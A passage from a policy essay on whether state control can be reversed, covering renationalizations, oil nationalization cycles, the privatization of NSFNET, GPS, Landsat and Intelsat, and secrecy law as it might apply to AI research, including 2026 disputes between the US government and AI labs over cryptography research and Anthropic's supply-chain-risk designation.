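Contract length explains much of the difference in cost. In 2008 Chicago leased its parking meters to investors for 75 years in return for $1.15 billion, and it must compensate them when it takes metered spaces out of use. To end the deal early, it would have to buy out decades of expected income. A short contract avoids such a buyout but gives a company little reason to make investments that take longer than the contract to pay off. The British train contracts could be short because other firms owned the trains and Network Rail owned the track.

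A government that pays owners little compensation when it renationalizes a company saves money at first, but investors may later demand a higher return to cover the risk of the same treatment. A state that has lost its engineers may also struggle to run a network well after taking it back, as the first years after Railtrack suggest.

### How common reversals are

The best-known count of services returned to cities is in *The Future Is Public* (2020), a book by researchers at the Transnational Institute, a campaigning research group in Amsterdam. It lists more than 1,400 cases in 58 countries since 2000. About a third are new public services that no private company had run before, so they are not reversals. The list also depends on unions, campaigners and researchers to report cases, so a famous dispute over a city's water is much more likely to appear than a small town's decision to renew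 a contract. Above all, the researchers did not count new privatizations over the same years, and without that number nobody can tell whether public operation is growing overall.

American surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask the same questions of thousands of local governments, whether or not anything newsworthy has happened. Every few years, the International City/County Management Association asks officials who provides each of several dozen services. Hefetz and Warner compared the answers of governments that had responded more than once. Between 1992 and 1997, these governments newly contracted out about 18 percent of services and took back about 11 percent. Between 1997 and 2002, they newly contracted out 12 percent and took back 18 percent. Officials who had taken a service back most often blamed poor quality, followed by disappointing savings.

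Many governments did both at once, which suggests that managers were adjusting particular services rather than following a general belief about the state. In *Re-municipalization of public services: trend or hype?* (2021), Clifton, Warner and colleagues similarly found little sign of a worldwide movement back to public operation. Taking back a garbage contract is a much smaller step than nationalizing a company, so these surveys show how often reversals happen when they are easy.

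### Cycles in oil and other resources

Ownership has moved back and forth between the state and private investors most clearly in oil, gas and mining. Bolivia took over foreign oil companies in 1937 and 1969, opened the industry to private investors in the 1990s, and nationalized its gas in 2006. Argentina sold the oil company YPF in the 1990s and seized a controlling stake from the Spanish firm Repsol in 2012. Two years later it agreed to pay Repsol $5 billion in bonds.

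Chang, Hevia and Loayza tried to explain such sequences in *Privatization and Nationalization Cycles* (2018). They combined historical evidence and case studies with a mathematical model in which a country chooses between equality and efficiency. State ownership spreads the income from a resource more evenly but weakens people's incentive to work. When the world price of the resource is high, private ownership creates very unequal incomes, which strengthens the case for nationalization. When the price falls, there is less to share out and lost output matters more, so privatization becomes attractive. A government that can tax resource profits effectively has less to gain from owning the firm.

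If changing an industry's owner is costly, a government will not do it every time the price moves. Suppose it nationalizes when oil rises above $90 a barrel and sells when oil falls below $40. At $60 it does neither, so the industry may be public or private, depending on which limit the price crossed last. State ownership can therefore look like a ratchet for many years. Comparing 1965 with 1980, after oil prices had soared, would show state ownership rising almost everywhere, but comparing 1980 with 1998 would show many governments selling.

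Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin tested part of this explanation in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), using data on oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006. Governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions placed few limits on the executive. The second finding suggests that veto points protect private owners, just as they protect emergency powers. The study offers less evidence on privatization because it covers only nationalizations. The usual explanations for privatization are low prices, heavy debts and badly run state firms, but these often occur together, so their effects are hard to separate.

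The European cases fit this pattern poorly. Railtrack and British Steel returned to state control because they were failing, not because of a resource boom. EDF was also in difficulty when the state bought out its shareholders, even though electricity prices were very high. Governments seem to have at least two reasons to nationalize, to capture a large profit or to keep an essential service running, and a model built to explain the first cannot predict the second.

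## Government-built networks opened to private operators

Governments have built several communication and satellite networks that, like the wartime rubber plants, had no former owner to return to. Most of these networks began as research or defense programs, not as responses to a sudden emergency, so they are better evidence about whether a government can give up control of what it has built than about whether crises expand its power.

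### NSFNET

The best documented case is NSFNET, the main high-speed network, or backbone, that linked the smaller networks of the early American internet. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, started it in 1986 to connect five supercomputer centers and an atmospheric research center. Scientists overloaded it within about a year.

In 1987 the NSF invited bids to run a faster backbone. It received three technically acceptable offers, at $40 million, $25 million and $14 million, and took the cheapest, from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, and its partners IBM and MCI. Kesan and Shah (2001), in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, explain that the partners could bid so low because they shared the costs. IBM promised $10 million in equipment and services, the state of Michigan offered $5 million, and MCI discounted its lines by about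 $5 million. The NSF eventually paid $57.9 million, after it extended the agreement from five years to seven and a half and the partners built a much faster network.

Karen Frazer's *NSFNET*, a history written for Merit, describes how campus networks connected to regional networks, which connected to the backbone. The regional networks were separate organizations that had to find other income because the NSF's grants did not cover their costs. All three tiers used TCP/IP, a set of communication rules that any manufacturer could build into its equipment.

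Traffic rose from about 500 million packets a month in 1989 to 19 billion in September 1992 and more than 86 billion at its peak. (Networks divide data into small units called packets.) By April 1995 the backbone linked 50,766 networks in 93 countries.

#### The rule against commercial traffic

The NSF allowed only traffic that supported research and education. The legal database Lexis could serve law students over NSFNET, for example, but not Apple's legal department. The NSF relied on users to police themselves, and people at a congressional hearing in 1992 described continual violations.

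The NSF also encouraged the regional networks to find commercial customers, because more users would lower the cost for everyone. But a Merit manager recalled wondering whether Merit, which already served thirty Michigan colleges, would have to build a second network for Ford.

The ban gave private companies a reason to build their own backbones, as the NSF had expected. In 1989 two founders of New York's regional network set up a company, PSI, partly because a nonprofit could not raise venture capital. Kesan and Shah report that nearly all the later commercial backbone companies grew out of regional networks in this way. So by the time the government wanted to leave, it had helped create several firms that could take over.

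#### The contractors' commercial arm

In September 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI announced a new nonprofit, Advanced Network & Services (ANS), which would run the NSFNET backbone as Merit's subcontractor. A week earlier the NSF had agreed in a letter that ANS could connect commercial users. Neither side made the agreement public for almost a year. In May 1991 ANS created a for-profit subsidiary to sell commercial access over the same lines that carried NSFNET, which no competitor could do.

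PSI and other companies linked their networks through the Commercial Internet Exchange, but ANS refused to join on the standard terms. At the hearing in March 1992, PSI's chief executive compared the NSF's arrangement with ANS to "giving a federal park to K-mart." ANS connected to the exchange that June. The NSF's inspector general later found that officials had kept no proper record of their reasons for the decision and that nobody had reviewed it. The inspector general also found that commercial use was consistent with the agency's purposes.

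The partners argued in their defense that commercial income would pay for a better network than the NSF could afford alone. ANS often claimed to contribute twice as much to the backbone as the NSF did. The journalist Gordon Cook checked this against ANS's tax documents. On the most generous reading, ANS had contributed 4 percent more than the government, and on a stricter one it had made a profit. Private money may still have improved the network, but ANS's claim about how much it contributed looks badly exaggerated.

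Congress relaxed the rule on commercial traffic in late 1992, allowing NSFNET to carry such traffic as long as it made the network more useful for research and education.

#### The access points and the shutdown

If the NSF had simply left the backbone to ANS, it would have created a private monopoly. Britain had faced the same difficulty with BT and had answered it with a regulator and a price cap. The NSF redesigned the network instead, so that several private backbones could replace the public one. It published a draft in June 1992 and received more than 240 pages of comments, many from firms worried that a few companies would win everything. The final plan, in the National Science Foundation's *Network Access Point Manager Routing Arbiter Regional Network Providers* (1993), had four parts:

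- Network access points, where competing backbones would exchange traffic. Sprint ran the one for New York, MFS the one for Washington, Ameritech the one in Chicago, and Pacific Bell the one in California.
- A routing arbiter, which kept the directions for sending data consistent across the different backbones. Merit shared this job with an institute at the University of Southern California.
- Subsidies for the regional networks, which the NSF would phase out over four years. The networks would use the money to buy service from companies that connected to the access points.
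- A new high-speed network, run by MCI, for researchers with unusual needs.

The regional networks could therefore move to private suppliers one at a time while the old backbone was still running. None met the October 1994 deadline for leaving it, but they moved over the next six months, and the NSF shut the backbone down on April 30, 1995. It announced the end of its support for the access points in August 1996.

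The government had almost nothing to sell, because it had been paying contractors for a service and they had supplied the lines and equipment. America Online paid ANS $35 million for its network business.

Planning for the exit began long before the shutdown. Senator Al Gore's 1989 bill for a national research network provided that the network should "be phased out when commercial networks can meet the networking needs" of researchers. The NSF also had its own reason to leave, because the backbone took money from other research. The agency's networking director, Stephen Wolff, argued that an agency with limited money cannot start new things unless it stops doing old ones. Theories of lock-in, by contrast, usually assume that an agency will defend its programs.

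Kesan and Shah support privatization but think the NSF handled it badly. The redesign had made competition technically possible, but a few large companies dominated the backbone market afterwards. No rule required them to exchange traffic with smaller rivals on fair terms, so they could decide whom to connect with and at what price.

### Oversight of internet naming

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numbers computers use. It depends on a single master list at the top, so competing companies cannot each run their own version. ICANN, a California nonprofit, managed the central records under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the U.S. Commerce Department.

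NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) describes the handover as part of a nearly twenty-year effort to privatize the naming system. In March 2014 the agency said it intended to give up its role and set criteria for a replacement. Companies, engineers and other internet users then worked out a proposal, which NTIA accepted in June 2016. Opponents sued to stop the handover. *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) reports that a federal judge in Galveston, Texas, turned them down and that the contract expired on October 1.

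Very little changed in practice. ICANN had already been doing the work, and an ICANN affiliate took it over, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). The government gave up its position as the other party to the contract, which had let it set conditions or choose another operator. Letting the contract expire was easy, as with the English train services, because a capable operator was in place and the state had nothing to buy or sell.

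The government kept some control. Under a separate agreement with Verisign, the company that runs the .com domain, the Commerce Department could still limit .com prices. There was a good reason for such a limit. Kesan and Shah recount that the government had earlier given Network Solutions, the firm that registered domain names, a monopoly over a fast-growing business. A buyer paid $3.9 million for the firm in 1995, and its market value later reached $21 billion.

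### GPS

The American military still operates the Global Positioning System (GPS), although people sometimes say it handed the system over to the private sector. The Defense Department developed GPS, and the U.S. Space Force runs the satellites today. The government opened the signal to civilians and later stopped deliberately degrading it. Private companies took over making civilian receivers and most of the use of GPS.

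Until 2000 the U.S. military deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian GPS signal, a practice called Selective Availability. A 1996 presidential directive had promised to end this by 2006. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, announced that it would stop at midnight on May 1, six years early. The signal remained free, and civilians could now find their position up to ten times more accurately, so an emergency crew could tell which side of a highway to go to.

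The Defense Department made the recommendation. In a White House (2000) briefing on the decision, an official said that the Joint Staff had been working on a plan since December 1998. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in a particular region, so it no longer needed to degrade the signal worldwide.

The commercial stakes had also grown. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than four million users and projected that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years. These users had an interest in keeping the signal accurate.

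For some years a president could still order the military to degrade the signal again. In September 2007, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007), George W. Bush accepted a Defense Department recommendation to stop buying satellites with that capability. This was a stronger commitment than a promise or even a statute, because a later government cannot switch on a feature that a satellite does not have. But the decision applies only to Selective Availability, and the military can still deny the signal regionally.

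### A failed transfer and a slow one

#### Landsat

The Landsat satellites have photographed the earth's land surface since 1972. The U.S. Congress' *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984* (1984) was meant to move the program into private hands. The government chose EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes, to run the satellites and sell the images. It expected to subsidize the company until sales could support new satellites.

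Sales never grew enough. The main users were scientists and public agencies, who valued the images but had small budgets, and EOSAT charged thousands of dollars for a single scene. In 1992 Congress found that the cost of the data had impeded scientific and public use, and that full commercialization was not achievable "within the foreseeable future," though it kept this as a long-term goal (U.S. Code, 2008). Congress repealed the 1984 act on October 28, 1992, according to the U.S. Code's *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization*.

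The new law put the next satellite, Landsat 7, under government management. The U.S. Code's *Data policy for Landsat 7* called for selling basic images at the cost of filling each order and for the United States to keep ownership of them. Private firms could still earn money by processing the images for customers. This resembles GPS, where the state provides the basic signal and companies build products on it.

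Landsat's return to government, usually dated to 1992, took until 2001 because EOSAT and its successor kept operating two older satellites. The company's new satellite, Landsat 6, failed to reach orbit in 1993. If it had worked, the commercial program might have lasted longer, but it would probably still have had too few customers who could pay.

National security was another reason to continue the program, and Bush (1992) named it among the purposes the images served in *Statement on Signing the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992*. But Congress gave more weight to cost and uncertain funding in its findings.

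#### Intelsat

Intelsat, which some writers have proposed as a model for an international AI project, was an organization of governments that ran communication satellites. The United States passed a law in 1962 to prepare for it, and it began work in 1964. Its owners were mostly national telephone monopolies, which were also its main customers, but the American member, Comsat, was a private company.

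Intelsat had paying customers from the start, yet its privatization took thirty-seven years. For much of that time it had little competition, and its owners had no reason to want any. Privatization also needed broad agreement among its member governments, which eventually numbered more than 140.

Private satellite companies complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and had legal privileges they lacked. In the ORBIT Act of 2000, Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the American market unless it privatized on acceptable terms. According to *Tax Policy*, a report by the congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a Bermuda company on July 18, 2001, and lost its tax exemption. A small treaty organization remained to see that the company kept serving poorer countries.

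GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) reported that most of the steps in the process had taken place, but the company had still not sold shares to the public three years after the transfer.

### What made transfer possible

The five cases differ on four points that plausibly affect whether a government can give up control. An open technical standard here means a published specification that any company can build to. The ratings are rough judgments.

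| Network | Paying customers | Several possible operators | Open technical standard | Military need for control | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSFNET | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | Private backbones from 1995 |
| Naming oversight | Yes, for names | No | Yes | Low | Nonprofit oversight from 2016 |
| GPS satellites | No, the signal is free | No | Yes, for the civilian signal | High | Still military |
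| Landsat | Too few | Few | Partly | Some | Returned to government |
| Intelsat | Yes | By the 1990s | Yes, for ground stations | Low | Private from 2001 |

Paying customers seem to matter most in whether a government-built network can pass to private operators. The internet backbone, the domain name system and Intelsat could support themselves, while Landsat could not. GPS might have found customers if the government had charged for the signal, but a fee would have discouraged the wide use it wanted.

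Competition affected how a transfer turned out more than whether it happened. The government let Network Solutions profit from a monopoly, and later gave up oversight of internet naming even though only one body at a time can keep the master list. Kesan and Shah call private competition a prerequisite for privatization, but their condition makes more sense as advice about protecting customers.

Open standards let the regional networks change suppliers without replacing their equipment. They also let thousands of firms build on the GPS signal without requiring the government to give up the satellites. This suggests that open standards make it easier to share the use of a system, but that control of the system depends on other things.

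GPS is weaker evidence for a military veto than it appears, because its satellites combined a high military need with a free signal and a single operator. Any of the three could explain why the government kept them. Five cases cannot separate these influences, because four yes-or-no factors have sixteen possible combinations and five cases can cover at most five.

NSFNET alone shows that a government can leave a network it created even with no former owner pressing for its return. Landsat shows that a law ordering commercialization is not enough to make the transfer succeed. Neither case indicates how often such transfers succeed.

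Political timing may also have helped the transfers. Kesan and Shah note that by the early 1990s both American parties favored deregulation and competition in telecommunications, and Intelsat was privatized in the same political climate. A government with other views might have kept the same networks, regardless of their customers or standards. None of the five transfers required releasing secret research, which raises separate problems.

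A fairer test would begin with every network a government has built, including those it never tried to transfer. Weather satellites would be useful to include because the Reagan administration proposed selling them along with Landsat. Congress forbade the sale of the weather satellites in the same 1984 act that put Landsat on the market.

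## Secrecy records and the classification of AI research

Ending secrecy is harder than returning a seized railroad to its owner. The government has to find the documents that contain the secret and get the consent of every agency with an interest in them, and it can't take the knowledge back if the release turns out to be a mistake. American law has several ways to impose secrecy. For AI, the most important difference between them is whether they cover research that a private company funds and conducts itself.

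### How classification works

The general classification system is based on presidential orders, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, supervises it. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) lists three levels, defined by the harm that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

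An official with special authority makes an original classification decision when they first rule that information needs protection. A derivative decision applies an existing ruling to a new document, as when an analyst repeats a missile's secret range in a memo. The analyst needs no special authority, only a clearance (government approval after a background check) and a source document or guide to follow.

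Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, historically valuable records are automatically declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25. This works as a sunset clause, but it has nine exemptions, including ones for code-breaking, war plans and advanced weapons technology. Most exempt records come up for declassification again at 50 years, and a few kinds, such as the names of informants, at 75.

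The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An AI lab's own research is normally none of these.

Congress created a separate category for nuclear knowledge, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers data on making nuclear weapons, producing their explosive material, and using that material for energy, no matter who worked it out. Lawyers call such data "born secret," because a physicist with no government connection would in principle create a secret by writing down a new bomb design. The 25-year rule does not apply to these data, which stay secret until the Department of Energy releases them. The Defense Department must also agree if they concern the military use of weapons.

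The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. If a defense agency objects to a patent application, the patent office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and an inventor who discloses it can go to prison. The Federation of American Scientists, which collects the patent office's figures, counted 5,135 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2010 and 5,784 at the end of fiscal 2017. Each order expires after a year unless an agency renews it. But the law suspends the renewal requirement during some national emergencies, so orders under Truman's Korean War emergency could remain in force into the late 1970s without review.

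### Why a secret is hard to end

An official who releases the wrong paragraph can lose their security clearance and their career. The 2009 order also allows penalties for needless classification, but agencies rarely impose them. Classification guides often leave staff to decide for themselves, and a cautious employee will probably choose secrecy. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found faults in all but one. Three gave no specific reasons for secrecy or left too much to the reader's judgment, and one did not properly state when the secrecy should end.

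Each secret also spreads into other documents. The counts below come from ISOO's *Report to the President 2004* and infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017).

| | Fiscal 2004 | Fiscal 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original decisions | 351,150 | 39,240 |
| Derivative decisions | 15,294,087 | 55,206,368 |
| Derivative decisions per original decision | 44 | 1,407 |
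| Pages declassified | 28.4 million | 43.9 million |

Original classification decisions fell by almost 90 percent while derivative ones more than tripled. Part of that increase came from a change in how agencies count e-mail and other electronic records. Even so, officials now copy old secrets far more often than they create new ones, and a later government would have to trace all the copies.

The pace of release has varied greatly. Bill Clinton's 1995 order set the first firm 25-year deadline and led agencies to release old records in bulk. They declassified about 204 million pages in fiscal 1997, seven times the 2004 figure. Releases then fell as agencies ran out of easy records and Congress required a closer search for nuclear data. By 2009 the National Archives had a backlog of more than 400 million pages. A deadline forces agencies to review records but doesn't ensure that they release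 them. In fiscal 2016 agencies reviewed 102.2 million pages and released 43 percent of them.

A document often contains information from several agencies, and each can veto the release of its own part. If three agencies each approve 80 percent of pages, and their objections are unrelated, only 51 percent are released. The commission that Congress created to investigate the September 11 attacks wanted its records made public. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) lists two sets that were still secret more than two decades later: a 7,000-word summary of intelligence reports and seventeen interview transcripts. The board, which can only advise, has recommended both for priority release.

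Outsiders can ask for a particular document and appeal if an agency refuses. The appeals panel has often released at least part of what an agency withheld, but most cases take many years, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*. A requester also has to know roughly what to ask for. Unlike the railroad companies, which knew exactly what the government had taken from them, people who would benefit from a secret discovery usually do not know it exists.

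Secrecy also affects the people who know the secret. Cleared employees sign lifelong agreements not to disclose what they learn, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without permission. An engineer who spends ten years on secret work can't take the methods to another firm. If most of a field worked this way, few people outside the government's system might be able to resume civilian work after the secrecy ended.

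### Secrets that governments gave up

Civil nuclear power is the largest counterexample. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, and a company could not have designed a power plant without seeing secret data. In 1954 Congress let private firms own reactors under license and obtain clearances to see the data. Soviet and British progress had weakened the case for a monopoly, Dwight Eisenhower had just offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and American manufacturers wanted the business. Weapons data stayed secret, and the government still owned the fuel until 1964.

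Research on controlled fusion, which would produce power by joining light atoms, began in secret in the United States in 1951. In April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb program, described Soviet fusion experiments in a lecture at a British laboratory. The United States and Britain released most of their work in time for a conference in Geneva in September 1958. By then, researchers on all sides knew a working reactor was a long way off, which made secrecy less useful and exchanging results more valuable. Much of the research on laser fusion, whose physics is closer to that of a hydrogen bomb, stayed secret until the 1990s.

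Ronald Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research prevented new secrecy rather than reversing secrecy already in place. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning from American universities, and in 1982 Defense Department objections led researchers to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel then found that universities accounted for very little of the leakage. Under the directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to use classification where control was necessary. The directive defined fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as distinct from a company's proprietary research. It therefore protects a university's AI research from restriction more than it protects a frontier lab's unpublished methods.

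The fight over encryption was about exports, because the US government classified strong codes as munitions until the 1990s. American software companies were losing sales to foreign firms, online shopping needed strong encryption, and researchers were suing. The Commerce Department lifted most of the limits in January 2000. But web software still contained the weak codes that companies had built to satisfy the old rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

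Britain kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for twenty-one years after the idea became public, which shows how long secrecy can outlast its purpose. The technique lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, and it protects most internet traffic. James Ellis, who worked at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, conceived of it by 1970, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in the United States in 1976, so British secrecy delayed public knowledge of it by about six years at most. Three researchers at MIT independently found a version of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

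In the other cases, foreigners already had much of the knowledge, or domestic firms and scientists knew what they were missing and pressed for it. Neither was enough at GCHQ, probably because the agency also wanted to hide what it could do. Historians know about these cases because the secrets came out, so the cases probably make reversal look more common than it is.

### What the government could classify at an AI lab

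There are four main candidates:

- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Most leading labs already keep theirs private, so classification would mainly change who inside the company could handle them and whether it could sell access.
- Training methods. These are easier to remember and carry away than weights, and many are already public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017.
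- Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may itself contain Restricted Data. But outsiders can't judge a company's claims about safety if they never see results.
- Discoveries that models make, such as a new way to break a code. Another lab with a similar model may find the same thing.

Existing law is poorly suited to keeping private AI research secret. The government could attach secrecy rules to a contract with a lab or put inventions under secrecy orders, but a lab can avoid secrecy orders by never applying for a patent. A general ban on disclosing private AI research would probably need a new statute. The obvious model is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats as a reasonable precedent.

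#### The First Amendment

A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher favor restricting dangerous AI research, but they conclude that classifying it would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War.

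They think the algorithms used to train a model are probably protected speech, because engineers write and discuss them, but that the weights probably are not, because they are instructions to a machine. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who sued over the export rules for an encryption program he wrote as an academic project. He won in the lower courts, but the government loosened the rules before a final ruling, so the law remains unsettled.

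The born-secret rule has had only one serious test. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no clearance and relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's ideas secret.

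Prosecuting someone after publication is also awkward. Mark and Scher note that a trial may reveal more secrets, so agencies often punish leaks through internal discipline instead. This works on people who need a clearance to keep their jobs, but it works much less well on a graduate student who finds the same result independently.

#### Foreign staff

Clearances normally go only to U.S. citizens, and many leading AI researchers in the United States are from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions had undergraduate degrees from China and 37 percent had them from the United States. Some of the researchers from abroad have since become citizens, but a lab that had to exclude the rest would lose staff to rivals, possibly including foreign ones. Export rules raise the same problem even when research is unclassified, because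 they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country.

### The NSA's request

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, tried to restrict AI research without legally classifying it. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly out of fear that China could steal the work.

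The New York Times reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two anonymous sources, added that Google had also paused work in November and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that all the companies had complied.

The NSA was also considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. One source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

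In their joint statement of December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

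A voluntary arrangement like this largely avoids the constitutional problem, because a company is free not to publish. A court could intervene if officials had coerced the company, but someone would have to sue, and the companies depend on the government's goodwill in other matters, including its unpublished framework for reviewing new models. The arrangement also has no public expiry date and no appeals panel.

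The same company had been open about similar work a few months earlier. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the autumn discoveries did affect some deployed cryptography, according to a statement by the NSA and two other federal offices. The statement described no immediate and widespread threat. Still, the effect on deployed cryptography could justify the secrecy without any general turn against openness.

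Some of the secret also got out, because the government had to tell people to replace their encryption and its advice contained clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how one expert inferred an attack on a common type of encryption, called elliptic-curve cryptography, from which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Similarly, in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

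### Secrecy against openness

The best argument for secrecy is that publication and theft are also irreversible. If someone copies a model's weights or learns how to break a widely used code, no later decision can undo it. A government that is unsure can therefore keep a finding secret now and publish it next year. Delay can also change what a rival does. Mark and Scher cite the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear results before the American government required it. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

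This argument assumes that somebody will reconsider next year, and the declassification record makes that doubtful. Waiting also has drawbacks. Soghoian argues that without solid information people panic and rush to replace their encryption, which could take down important systems. A Reuters source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to code-breaking and Chinese labs kept working, the pause would have used up about two thirds of the lead.

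The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing and testing replacements (quoted in Willison, 2026). Public attacks show which of the new codes can be trusted.

The case for keeping the autumn discoveries secret temporarily seems fairly strong. Companies can switch to the new codes without knowing how to break the old ones, so secrecy harms defenders less than usual, though it makes it hard for them to judge how fast to move. The secret would also lose much of its value once most systems had switched. It would keep some value because spies may have stored old messages that the attack could unlock, and an agency could cite those messages as a reason for secrecy for decades.

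The case for secrecy is weaker for training methods and evidence that a model behaves dangerously. Many people are working on similar methods, so others may soon discover a secret one. Other labs need to hear about dangerous behavior to look for it in their own models, and no event like a switch of codes would make the secrecy unnecessary. Classification might still protect weights better than a company does, through vetted staff and guarded buildings, but it can fail. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, despite the laboratory's tight secrecy.

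### How far nuclear history fits

Nuclear secrecy began inside a wartime government project that employed most of the experts. AI companies, by contrast, developed their models privately, drawing on decades of open research, and sell them to the public. The nuclear comparison is closer when only a few labs could make a discovery and they report it to the government before anyone publishes it.

Control over bomb material also backed up nuclear secrecy. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within three years they had a credible design. They still could not have built it without plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That control probably made it easier for Congress to open up civilian nuclear data in 1954.

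Mark and Scher suggest that computer chips could be AI's equivalent of nuclear material. The comparison is reasonable for training a frontier model, which takes an enormous number of chips. It works less well afterwards, because running a copy of the finished model takes far fewer.

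## Federal control over American AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The NSA's cryptography request was one of several controls the US government placed on AI companies in 2026, and some of the others have already ended. These controls are the most direct evidence of how government control over AI starts and stops, though they cover only a few months.

Donald Trump began his second term by removing controls on AI developers. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced models. Both controls had lasted less than fifteen months, and Trump could end them without a vote in Congress.

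### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they later disagreed over how the military could use its Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors in their Pentagon work.

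Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade association CCIA, describes both rulings. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California found that the designation under the first law was unconstitutional retaliation and rested on an "empty invocation of national security." On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

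The appeals judges disagreed about whether Anthropic's motive mattered. Congress had defined a supply chain risk in terms of acts such as sabotaging a system or otherwise manipulating it to "deny" its operation. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority answered that to manipulate something can simply mean to control it skillfully, so Anthropic's conduct was enough, whatever its motive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

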